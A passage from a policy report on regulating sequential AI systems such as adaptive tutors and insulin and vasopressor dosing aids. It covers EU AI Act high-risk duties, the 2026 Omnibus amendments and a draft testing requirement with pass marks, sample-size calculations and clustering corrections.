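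John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, criticized the pilot in *The Salt Lake Tribune*. According to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, Whyte wrote that physicians must be able to trust that such systems have been rigorously evaluated before they become part of care. The supervised stage partly addresses this concern, because a physician can stop a bad renewal during the evaluation. That protection ends once the software acts alone, so the evidence from the 250 cases has to justify removing it.

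Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, but software that prescribes resembles both a doctor and a device.

Renewals are sequential decisions too. A patient whose kidneys slowly fail may look acceptable at each renewal and go a year or more without seeing a doctor. If the first 250 renewals come from 250 different patients, reviewers will see only one decision for each. To test for this hazard, the state would have to follow some patients through several renewals and have a physician examine them independently at the end.

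## The EU AI Act: one set of high-risk duties for schools and hospitals

The United States regulates medical devices and school software under separate laws, while the European Union covers both in one law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Act classes some tutoring programs and some drug-dosing programs as "high-risk" and gives their providers the same duties. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. The school or hospital that uses the system is its deployer. Before the high-risk duties took effect, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them and change some details.

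### Two routes to high-risk status

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that are high-risk because of the decisions AI makes about people. Four are in education: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes covers essay-scoring software. It also explicitly includes using those outcomes to steer a person's learning, so it covers an AI tutor that estimates what a pupil knows and picks the next exercise. A chatbot that only answers questions is a less clear case, because it may never evaluate what the pupil has learned.

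Providers can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. Systems that profile people do not qualify. An adaptive tutor almost certainly profiles pupils, since it automatically estimates each pupil's abilities.

An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that a notified body must assess under device law. A notified body is an independent organization that a national authority has approved to check products before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this check for software that informs treatment decisions, so the vasopressor system would be high-risk even if a clinician decided every dose. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, says that only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk category.

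This route nearly changed in 2026. Annex I of the Act sorts product laws into two sections. Products covered by Section A must meet the high-risk duties directly, while very little of the Act applies to products covered by Section B until lawmakers write similar duties into those products' own laws. Medical Device Network reports that the European Parliament voted in March to move medical devices to Section B. The final Omnibus moved machinery but left medical devices in Section A.

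The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI feature that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. One that managed an insulin pump's battery would still count, because a flat battery would stop the insulin supply.

A less visible change could have a larger effect. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit for products whose own laws already protect people at least as well. For example, it could decide that device makers' existing risk management is equivalent to the Act's. Patients would then lose one of the Act's most useful protections, pass marks fixed before testing, unless device law also requires them. The Omnibus forbids limits that reduce overall protection, and it doesn't let the Commission use this route to limit the duty to monitor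 systems after release. The route could also change again, because in December 2025 the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to Section B, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

### When the duties apply

The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The high-risk duties now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses in Annex III, including all four in education. They apply from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices.

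Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. If one copy was sold before the deadline, later copies of the same model are exempt too. A company could therefore release an AI tutor in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which should include many products for state schools and public hospitals.

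Chatbot tutors will probably lose this protection soon, since their makers often replace the underlying model. For products that change slowly, the rule gives companies a reason to avoid major repairs. If fixing a fault in an old dosing program involves a significant redesign, the company may have to bring the whole product up to the new requirements, which it can avoid by leaving the fault alone. Medical device law still requires the company to deal with dangerous faults, but education has no equivalent product law.

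### What the duties require

The table paraphrases the five duties most relevant to sequential systems.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Closest equivalent | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance | Failure analysis, with an acceptance criterion | The metrics, the thresholds and how much risk is acceptable |
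| Data (Article 10) | Use data that represent the people and setting the system is for, and look for gaps and biases | External validation, in part | Which differences between settings matter |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | A control for hazards that the failure analysis finds | How to show that people catch errors |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, declare it, and make the system resilient to errors and faults | Out-of-distribution testing, in part | What level is appropriate and which disturbances to test |
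| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use | Continuing failure analysis | How large a decline requires action |

Most of these duties depend on the system's *intended purpose*, the Act's nearest equivalent to an operating envelope. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, repeats the Act's definition, which includes the specific context and conditions of use and takes into account the provider's advertising as well as its instructions. A company that advertises its tutor as raising exam results has therefore made that part of the purpose and should have to test it, though it would have much less to prove if it promised only to recommend exercises.

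Article 9 comes closest to requiring systematic failure analysis. The provider has to consider normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as pupils who guess quickly to get easier exercises. It also has to consider whether the system could harm people under 18. But the analysis covers only risks that better design or information could reasonably reduce. A provider might therefore leave out the risk that a ward has too few nurses at night to act on a recommendation, even though a hospital would want to know about it.

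The same article requires the provider to fix its pass marks before testing, but doesn't set them or specify what to count. If an AI tutor wrongly concludes that a pupil has mastered a skill in 2% of cases, and the errors are independent, about a third of pupils would be moved on too early at least once over a year with 20 skills. This tutor would easily meet a limit of 5% errors per skill but far exceed a limit of 5% of pupils moved on too early in a year. The Act permits either limit, as long as the provider can argue that its choice is appropriate.

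Article 10 requires data that reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system. A company that trained a sepsis policy on records from Boston would need to show that those records suit hospitals in Poland, or add Polish records. This is a good rule for a change of place or population. It does less about the shift that a policy causes by its own actions, because even perfectly representative Polish records contain only the doses that Polish clinicians chose. The missing trajectories that other doses would produce do not appear in the text, but a strict reading would treat them as a data gap that the provider has to identify.

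Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias between subgroups when no other data would do. The Omnibus extends this permission, under strict safeguards, to schools and hospitals that deploy these systems, though the permission does not require them to run such tests.

Robustness under Article 15 means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those arising from a system's interaction with people or other systems. Testing a system with delayed blood pressure readings would fit this definition well, but testing it in a second hospital fits less obviously, since a difference in patients isn't a fault.

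Article 15 also has a clause on feedback loops, but it applies only to systems that continue to learn after release and concerns biased outputs that later become inputs. It covers a tutor that retrains on its pupils' answers but not a dosing policy that stays fixed after release, even though each dose changes the blood pressure the policy reads an hour later. The general duty of robustness may still apply to the dosing policy, but a standard for sequential systems should remove the doubt by covering every system whose actions affect its later inputs.

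Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to take account of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine and to include a way to stop the system in a safe state. For an AI tutor, that can mean returning to the teacher's lesson plan. If a device controlling a vasopressor pump switched off, the patient's blood pressure could collapse, so its safe state might be to hold the last dose and sound an alarm. The article covers how the system is built and doesn't explicitly require a test of whether clinicians stop bad doses or teachers notice that a pupil is stuck.

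Monitoring under Article 72 must include relevant interactions with other AI systems. That would include interactions between the two programs that separately set fluids and vasopressors for the same patient. The original Act required the Commission to impose a template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027, three months before the education duties begin. Providers can adapt a voluntary template to their product, but they can also omit the hardest measurements, such as tests of what pupils can do without the tutor.

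### The missing standards

European lawmakers expected technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. Harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law presumes that a provider who follows a harmonised standard complies with the duties that standard covers.

These standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard was available. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It covers how a provider organizes its work, so it doesn't set how accurate a tutor or dosing aid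 must be.

The standard on risk management is further along than those on accuracy and robustness. CEN and CENELEC released the draft, prEN 18228, for comment in May 2026. It has separate clauses on test plans, testing in real-world conditions and reporting. Its definition of a risk management file comes from ISO 14971, the medical device standard. Like ISO 14971, it requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk and does not specify acceptable levels.

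Accuracy and robustness were once covered by a single standards project, which began in May 2025, according to DIN, Germany's standards body, but they now appear as two parts of a series. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives August 4, 2026 as the start date for the robustness part, and DIN gives the same date for accuracy. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as not specific to any sector. A standard that must suit both recruitment software and AI tutors is unlikely to set a maximum rate of wrong mastery estimates. It could still require providers to report errors per person and give a margin of error, since those requirements would suit almost any sector.

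The standards process has also drawn criticism. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This transparency matters to schools and patients because choices about what to measure can decide which products pass.

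### Who checks that a system complies

The provider of an educational AI system can assess its own compliance, even if no harmonised standard exists. It reviews its quality management and technical documents, declares that the system complies, and registers it in an EU database. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body can apply to assess. Apart from products, the list covers only biometric systems, such as face recognition, so no notified body can currently be designated to assess an AI tutor under the Act.

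A medical device that counts as high-risk goes to a notified body, which now has to check that it meets the AI duties as part of the ordinary device assessment. Bodies already approved under device law can do this if they have shown relevant competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028.

The Act gives practical reasons for the difference. Existing certifiers know product safety, and other risks are different in kind, so lawmakers limited outside assessment at least for the first years. An assessor who has spent a career on infusion pumps may have little insight into whether an AI tutor misjudges pupils still learning the language. Outside assessment also costs money, which could keep small companies out of schools, and many of a tutor's mistakes waste only a few minutes.

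That last argument doesn't hold for every use on the list. A wrong essay score can affect a pupil's placement for a year, and the family may never learn why. Errors in education are also harder to notice than a fall in blood pressure. In Massachusetts, the wrong essay scores were discovered only when a teacher noticed them. Under self-assessment, the company that profits from a product chooses the pass mark, runs the test and judges the result, and a school would struggle to repeat that work.

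A better rule would base the choice of assessor on the consequences of an error. Providers could assess their own systems for recommending exercises, while an independent body checked systems that decide exam results, placement or admission. The Commission can already extend independent assessment to education without a new law, though it must consider whether enough assessors are available.

Outside assessment also has limits. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, and if neither the law nor the standards set a required error rate, that body can only judge whether the manufacturer's own figure is reasonable. It still helps to have someone outside the company ask why the figure is 5% and not 1%.

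Device makers object to overlapping laws, not to outside assessment. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues for a single pathway, with the AI requirements contained in device law. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that ending double assessment saves a typical small machinery manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, and complains that medical companies won't benefit. The figure comes from an interested party and describes a different industry, but producing two sets of documents for one hazard analysis would be wasteful.

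By contrast, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned before the final deal that under Section B, medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the duties that come with it. That concern is justified as long as device law lacks equivalent duties. The Act already lets manufacturers combine the documents and tests it requires with those required by device law, which removes some of the duplication without leaving a gap in the requirements.

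Who supervises an AI tutor after release depends on who built its model. If one company makes both the model and the tutor, as Google does with Gemini, the Commission's AI Office supervises the tutor. If a company builds its tutor on someone else's model, national authorities do. National authorities supervise medical devices in both cases.

### An adaptive tutor and a dosing aid

The Act names few specific tests, so the table lists evidence that would reasonably meet each duty for the two invented systems. The tutor picks exercises based on its estimates of what pupils know, and the dosing aid recommends a vasopressor dose to a clinician every hour.

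| Evidence | Adaptive tutor | Dosing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Ages, subject, curriculum, languages and length of use | Patients, type of ward, drug, dose range and required measurements |
| Risk analysis | Moving pupils on too early, holding them back, and misjudging those still learning the language | Untreated low pressure, overdose, sudden dose changes and faulty readings |
| Pass marks fixed in advance | Highest acceptable share of pupils wrongly judged to have mastered a skill, checked with a separate test | Highest acceptable share of patients who get a dangerous recommendation at any point in their stay |
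| Data | Answers from schools like those that will use it, with results by group and a list of gaps | Records from hospitals like those that will use it, including local protocols and rarer conditions |
| Human oversight | Teachers can see why the tutor moved a pupil on, change the level and notice planted errors | Clinicians can see the inputs, reject a dose and catch planted bad doses |
| Accuracy and robustness | Declared accuracy, and results with skipped answers, lost connections and a new curriculum | Declared accuracy, and results with late or missing readings and a second program setting fluids |
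| Monitoring plan | Regular comparison with tests taken without the tutor, repeated after updates | Doses recommended, doses given and outcomes, with limits that trigger a review |
| Who reviews it before release | The provider | A notified body, along with the clinical evidence that device law requires |

The dosing aid's provider would already have gathered much of this evidence to comply with medical device law. A tutoring company may have none of it, and its deadline comes eight months earlier.

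When a provider builds on another company's model, the Act also requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Most free and open-source components are exempt from this rule, but general-purpose models are not. The Omnibus added fines for breaking it. In the US, the FDA has so far only suggested voluntary disclosure for medical chatbots.

A school can become a provider without intending to. If it uses a general chatbot that wasn't sold for high-risk uses to grade pupils' work, it has changed the system's purpose and may have to produce everything in the tutor's column itself. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help by sharing documents and known failure modes and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

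## Writing the requirement: test conditions, sample sizes and pass marks

The EU's AI Act requires providers to set pass marks before testing but lets them choose the numbers, and the FDA's proposal for generative devices doesn't specify numbers either. Requirements that do so need to state test conditions, sample sizes and limits for one kind of product at a time. The examples here are the invented mathematics tutor and an insulin-dose adviser, which is the supervised form of the weekly insulin agent. A clinician approves every change the adviser proposes, and its patients wear a glucose sensor. A trajectory is 12 weeks of advice for one patient, or one 50-exercise unit for one pupil.

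### A draft requirement

The limits below are a starting point, which clinicians and teachers would have to adjust.

| Clause | Insulin-dose adviser | Mathematics tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating envelope | Adults with type 2 diabetes on one daily injection, with named sensors and insulins. Pregnancy, severe kidney disease and recent surgery stay outside until evidence covers them | Named ages, curriculum, languages and length of use. Other groups stay outside until evidence covers them |
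| 2. Test conditions | Twelve, each with a stated type and severity of shift | At least a new school, next year's intake, a changed curriculum, rapid guessing and long absences |
| 3. Failures, counted per trajectory | Severe: glucose below 40 mg/dL, or a low that requires another person's help, while the patient follows the advice | Severe: ten wrong answers in a row with no alert to the teacher. False mastery: the pupil moves on, then fails an unaided test of the skill a week later |
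| 4. Forbidden actions | Raising the dose within a week of a reading below 54 mg/dL, or by more than 10% at once | Declaring mastery without any unaided answers |
| 5. Pass marks | Upper 95% confidence limit for severe failures below 1% in every condition, and no forbidden actions | The same for severe failures, and below 10% for false mastery |
| 6. Comparator | Diabetes specialists. Time in range at most 5 points lower | The same exercises in textbook order. Unaided test scores at most 0.1 SD lower |
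| 7. People | Clinicians stop at least 90% of planted bad doses and accept at least 90% of sound ones | Teachers act on at least 90% of planted alerts |
| 8. Failure register | For each failed trajectory: the first harmful decision, who was affected, what could have caught it, what the developer changed and the result of a retest | The same |
| 9. Staged release | A silent trial, then 300 patients, then 3,000 | About 650 pupils in 26 classes, then other schools inside the envelope |
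| 10. Suspension and retesting | Suspend after a forbidden action reaches a patient, or after three severe failures among the first 300. Retest after any change to the model, sensor or connected software | Suspend new enrolment if false mastery exceeds 10%. Retest after a new model or curriculum |

The adviser resembles products that the FDA already regulates. The FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) requires manufacturers to list every input, state how much data a recommendation needs and show that users understand the advice. The label must warn about problems such as time-zone changes, and the device may not dose automatically. But the rule sets no pass marks, requiring only "robust data" and dosing errors at a "clinically acceptable level".

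The sensor that supplies the readings faces a much more definite rule. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires that, when an adult's sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, the lower 95% confidence limit for the share of readings within 15 mg/dL of the blood value exceed 85%. The confidence limit makes it harder for a small study to pass. If readings were independent, 90 accurate ones out of 100 would give a lower limit of about 84% and fail, while 900 out of 1,000 would give about 88% and pass. The rule also prohibits some errors outright. For example, a sensor may never read below 70 mg/dL when the blood value is above 180 mg/dL. The draft uses both confidence limits and outright prohibitions.

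Clause 3 should also state how many consecutive low-glucose readings count as an event, so that a developer can't choose the number after seeing the results. *Exploring the impact of different definitions of level 1 and level 2* compared definitions of low glucose in 599 people with diabetes and found that the minimum duration made a significant difference.

Developers should run every test with any hard limits on the system's actions switched on, because those limits can make the system perform worse. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports that fixed safety rules often worsened glucose control when added to learned insulin policies in a simulator. An aggressive correction for high glucose pushed it too low, which triggered a recommendation to eat, and glucose rose sharply again.

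### Comparators and the people who use the advice

"As good as a human" is too vague to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that it could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or typical performance. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar insulin adviser with physicians who had more than ten years' experience, in 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes over five days. The trial set a specific pass mark beforehand. Patients on the system could spend at most 6 percentage points less time in the target glucose range than the physicians' patients. They spent 76.4% of the time in range and the physicians' patients 73.6%, an adjusted difference of 2.7 points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The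 system passed because the lower end of that interval was above −6.

The margin matters as much as the comparator, since 6 percentage points amount to 86 minutes a day. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with 75 people on the system, the true rate could still be almost 4%. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, so the envelope would have to exclude them too.

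Physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. The advice could have been excellent, or nobody may have checked it closely, and only planted errors can distinguish the two. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes that such a stress test report the task, people's performance before the advice went wrong, how it went wrong, how long the researchers observed them, and how people used the advice. In one dataset on judging art, people who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. Clause 7 therefore limits both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, because a clinician could stop every bad dose by rejecting everything. Stopping 29 out of 29 planted wrong doses is just enough to show a rate above 90%, if the decisions are independent.

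### Choosing the shifts

Records are the best guide to common shifts. A developer can compare sites and years, then set the moderate level of each shift at the size that 10% of trajectories exceed and the severe level at the size that 1% exceed. But records omit conditions that past treatment never produced, and may omit rare hazards. Clinicians and teachers can add these through the hazard analyses used in audits. The developer can then use simulation to find how large a shift the system can tolerate. If the adviser starts to fail when insulin sensitivity rises by 20%, and 5% of patients in the records had a larger rise, the developer has to improve the adviser or find a way to exclude those patients.

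Test conditions should include even ordinary differences between patients. Kwon and colleagues trained eight kinds of policy, each on a single virtual patient for one simulated day at a time, and tested them on nine others for seven days. The policies had to keep time in range above 80% and a risk score below 5. Seven of the eight met both limits on the training patient, with 83–89% of time in range, but missed both on new patients, with 74–78%. The eighth did poorly on all the patients. Training on one patient probably makes the gap larger than it would be for a commercial product, but the test is easy to copy.

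The description of a shift also has to include the details that make it dangerous. *Missing readings*, for example, is too vague. Software may fill a gap with an estimate, which may be too high if glucose is falling. *The Stationarity Bias* (2026) describes how an overestimate of glucose leads a controller to deliver too much insulin. A gap while glucose is falling is therefore a different test from a gap while it is steady.

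### Combining shifts without testing every combination

Four shifts with three levels each can combine in 81 ways. A *covering array* is a smaller set of combinations that still includes every pair of levels at least once. For the adviser, nine are enough:

| Condition | Insulin sensitivity | Sensor data missing | Missed injections, unreported | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usual | None | None | Usual |
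| 2 | Usual | 2 days a week | 1 a week | Extra bedtime snack |
| 3 | Usual | 4 days a week | 3 a week | Daytime fasting |
| 4 | 25% lower | None | 1 a week | Daytime fasting |
| 5 | 25% lower | 2 days a week | 3 a week | Usual |
| 6 | 25% lower | 4 days a week | None | Extra bedtime snack |
| 7 | 25% higher | None | 3 a week | Extra bedtime snack |
| 8 | 25% higher | 2 days a week | None | Daytime fasting |
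| 9 | 25% higher | 4 days a week | 1 a week | Usual |

The last three of the twelve conditions are patients from a second health system, patients who have just left hospital, and whichever combination clinicians consider most dangerous. As the number of shifts grows, testing pairs of shifts instead of every combination avoids more tests. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates the long-run effects of machine-learning systems, notes that 12 configurations can cover all pairs of ten two-level factors, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

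The case for testing pairs of settings comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report on 109 failures that led to recalls of medical devices. Testing all pairs could have detected 97% of them, and the most complex failure required four settings at once. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for very strong assurance. In the adviser's table, covering every combination of three would take 27 test conditions, and every combination of four would take all 81.

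Learned policies may not follow the same pattern. *TestifAI* (2026) lists as an assumption that simple interactions dominate, but a policy with thousands of parameters might fail only when several small shifts coincide. The guarantee also covers only the factors in the table, and *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, notes that an array's guarantee depends on which factors are chosen. The nine conditions don't specify the order of events. Missing three injections in week 2 and resuming in week 3, after the adviser has raised the dose, is more dangerous than missing three at random. Testers should vary the timing within each condition and follow up every failure by removing one shift at a time.

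### How many trajectories

If a system fails in a share *p* of independent trajectories, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For 1% the answer is 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. Drug regulators use a simpler form of this calculation, the *rule of three*. If nobody among *n* patients has a side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients, enough to rule out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000 if no case appeared. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 30 of the adviser's 300 test patients are over 80 and none has a severe failure,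 the rate in that group could still be nearly 10%.

A single failure doesn't have to end the test, but it raises the price. The tester then needs the chance of zero or one failures to be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) ≤ 0.05.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, a developer can require no failures in 299 trajectories or at most one in 473. The developer has to choose between these plans before testing. If the developer starts with 299 trajectories and adds 174 more after seeing one failure, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

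Testing twelve conditions gives a system twelve chances to pass one by luck. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by twelve, to about 0.42% for each condition. Each condition then needs 546 trajectories without a failure, or 6,552 in all.

The correction is needed if the developer may drop a failed condition from the envelope and release the product for the rest, because each of the twelve conditions is then a separate opportunity for error. If one failed condition blocks release altogether, an unsafe system can be released only if it passes by chance in the condition where it is unsafe. Its chance of release is then at most 5% even without the correction, and the developer needs only 299 trajectories per condition, or 3,588 in all. The draft allows narrower releases, so it needs the larger, corrected sample size.

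A zero-failure rule can also reject good systems. The last column of the table shows how often a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every condition would pass.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failures allowed | Trajectories | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0 | 299 | 74% |
| Below 1% | 1 | 473 | 92% |
| Below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 5% |
| Below 1% in each of 12 conditions, corrected | 0 | 546 each, 6,552 in all | 0.1% |
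| Below 1% in each of 12 conditions, corrected | 4 in each | 1,281 each, 15,372 in all | 89% |

A system ten times safer than the limit would almost never get through 6,552 trajectories without a failure. The last plan gives the same protection against unsafe systems and lets most good ones pass. The extra trajectories are easy to run in a simulator, so developers should usually choose this plan. Each failure still goes into the register, and the developer has to explain it.

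Limits on common failures need a different test plan. Suppose the limit is 10% and the tutor wrongly declares mastery for about 5% of pupils. If the test uses about 190 independent pupils and allows up to 12 failures, the tutor has roughly an 80% chance of passing.

The suspension rule in clause 10 comes from similar arithmetic. The chance of three or more severe failures among 300 patients is only 0.4% if the true rate is 0.1%, but over 99% if the true rate is 3%. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the rule triggers just over half the time, so it guards against unexpectedly high failure rates but does not measure the rate precisely.

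### Patients in one hospital and pupils in one class

These numbers assume that trajectories are independent. Patients in one hospital share staff and protocols, and pupils in one class share a teacher, so their failures tend to occur together. The usual correction multiplies the sample by the *design effect*,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of people per hospital or class and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With 25 people per group and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 299 trajectories become 1,017, from 41 hospitals. The 190 pupils become about 650, from 26 classes. The 6,552 trajectories for twelve conditions become about 22,300.

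Adding patients at the same hospitals soon stops helping. With ten hospitals and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample cannot exceed 10/0.1 = 100, even with a million patients. That is too few to support a claim of 1%, which needs at least 30 hospitals. Stronger clustering reduces the effective sample further. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 600 recordings, 20 from each of 30 people, are equivalent to only about 48 independent ones when ρ is 0.6. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark that generates many questions from each rule, clustering cut the effective sample about fortyfold, to around 130, and widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

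According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the design effect is only an approximation when applied to failure counts. A test without failures gives no information about how failures cluster, so the developer has to take ρ from earlier data or assume a cautious value.

Results from simulated trials also cluster by patient. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) tested an algorithm on the 100 adults in the latest Virginia–Padova simulator, a typical number. If failure depends mainly on the patient's physiology, running each adult 30 times gives 3,000 trajectories but little more evidence than running each adult once. A test with no failures would then rule out only a failure rate above about 3%, and to rule out lower rates the developer would need more virtual patients rather than more runs.

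### Safety integrity levels for unfamiliar conditions

Engineers already classify equipment by tolerable failure rates, and a requirement could extend that system to AI. In 2020, Lohn proposed adding a third class to the per-hour and per-use safety integrity levels, to cover performance outside the development data. Certifiers would sort situations into five groups by how far they are from those data, estimate how often each group occurs, and set an acceptable failure rate for each.

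Invented figures show why this is useful:

| Distance from development data | Share of trajectories | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 90% | 0.1% | 90 |
| Near | 8% | 0.5% | 40 |
| Somewhat outside | 1.5% | 2% | 30 |
| Far outside | 0.4% | 10% | 40 |
| Very far outside | 0.1% | 50% | 50 |

The overall failure rate is 0.25%, 2.5 times the rate a held-out test set would show. The two most distant groups make up one trajectory in 200 but account for as many failures as the 90% of trajectories that are in distribution.

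Lohn also argued that AI is less brittle than its reputation suggests. Five image classifiers of the time mostly lost accuracy gradually as Lohn blurred, darkened or covered parts of 1,000 images. A speech recognizer's error rate rose from 3% on clear read speech to 43% with simulated noise, while people's rose from 5% to 31%.

Later evidence supports the gradual decline, but a gradual loss of accuracy can produce a sudden loss of safety wherever the system has to make a yes-or-no decision. The seven insulin policies that Kwon and colleagues tested lost only about a tenth of their time in range on new patients, yet all seven crossed the safety limits. The hip fracture detector failed at its second hospital because its alert threshold was no longer suitable.

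A single distance is also no longer an adequate measure of shift, because shifts differ in kind as well as size. An adviser's conditions of use can be close to its development data for diet but far outside them for kidney function. A requirement should give failure rates for named conditions, as in the adviser's table, and weight each rate by how often its condition occurs.

A stronger reason not to call the results integrity levels is that engineers don't normally establish a software component's level by counting failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that software meets a level through development methods, which become more rigorous as the level rises. Testing alone couldn't establish the highest level, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing that would take about 300 million failure-free hours,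 or 34,000 years on one device. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, reports that AI is not currently used for functions at that level, partly because it remains vulnerable to unfamiliar data. A developer whose adviser passes at 1% per trajectory has useful evidence, but calling that result an integrity level, a term used in railway signalling, would suggest a different kind of assurance.

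Car standards have begun to cover AI since Lohn wrote. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as guidance on deriving safety requirements for AI components and on the quality and completeness of their data. Such guidance is closer to what hospitals and schools need than a fourth set of failure rates.

### Objections to mandatory testing

Nobody can list every condition in advance. A list of twelve conditions for the adviser would not have included a phone app that drains a pump's battery. Testers can go beyond the list with *fuzzing*, which feeds a system large numbers of random or altered inputs. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends it for unusual cases that a planned test suite misses. An auditor can also search freely for failures. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing such an audit shows that no failing groups above a minimum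 size exist only if the auditor's strategy would eventually settle on a failing group whenever there is one. Random sampling combined with a model of where errors occur can do this, but a list of favourite tricks does not. Even with a suitable strategy, the guarantee holds only as the number of cases grows without limit. Some failures will still appear first in use, so the draft limits the first release to 300 patients.

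Developers may also train their systems to pass a published test, as Kwon and colleagues warn about their own benchmark. Some of this training is welcome, because the requirement is meant to produce an adviser that copes with missing readings. It is harmful when the system learns the particular test cases. A regulator can publish the types of shift and the pass marks, keep the cases secret and generate new ones for each application. It can also test between the published levels. If those levels are two and four missing days a week, an adviser that fails in 0.5% of trajectories at both but in 3% with three missing days has been fitted to the published levels.

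Most of the 15,372 trajectories would come from a simulator, and simulators can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that one can be accurate on average and inaccurate in the extremes, which is where safety failures occur. The 2008 Virginia–Padova simulator had this weakness for low glucose. A developer can check for such errors while real patients use the product. Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, gives a method that resembles the betting audits of Zhou and colleagues. Each day, the monitor starts the simulator from the patient's current state, applies the treatment the patient actually received and runs it *M* times. A scoring rule *T* gives higher values to outcomes that look real rather than simulated. The monitor then multiplies its stake by

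*E* = (*M* + 1)*T*(*x*) / (*T*(*x*) + Σⱼ*T*(*y*ⱼ)),

where *x* is the patient's real outcome and the *y*ⱼ are the simulated ones. If the simulator is right, *x* is just one more draw and *E* averages 1, so the monitor can raise an alarm at a stake of 20, as in those audits.

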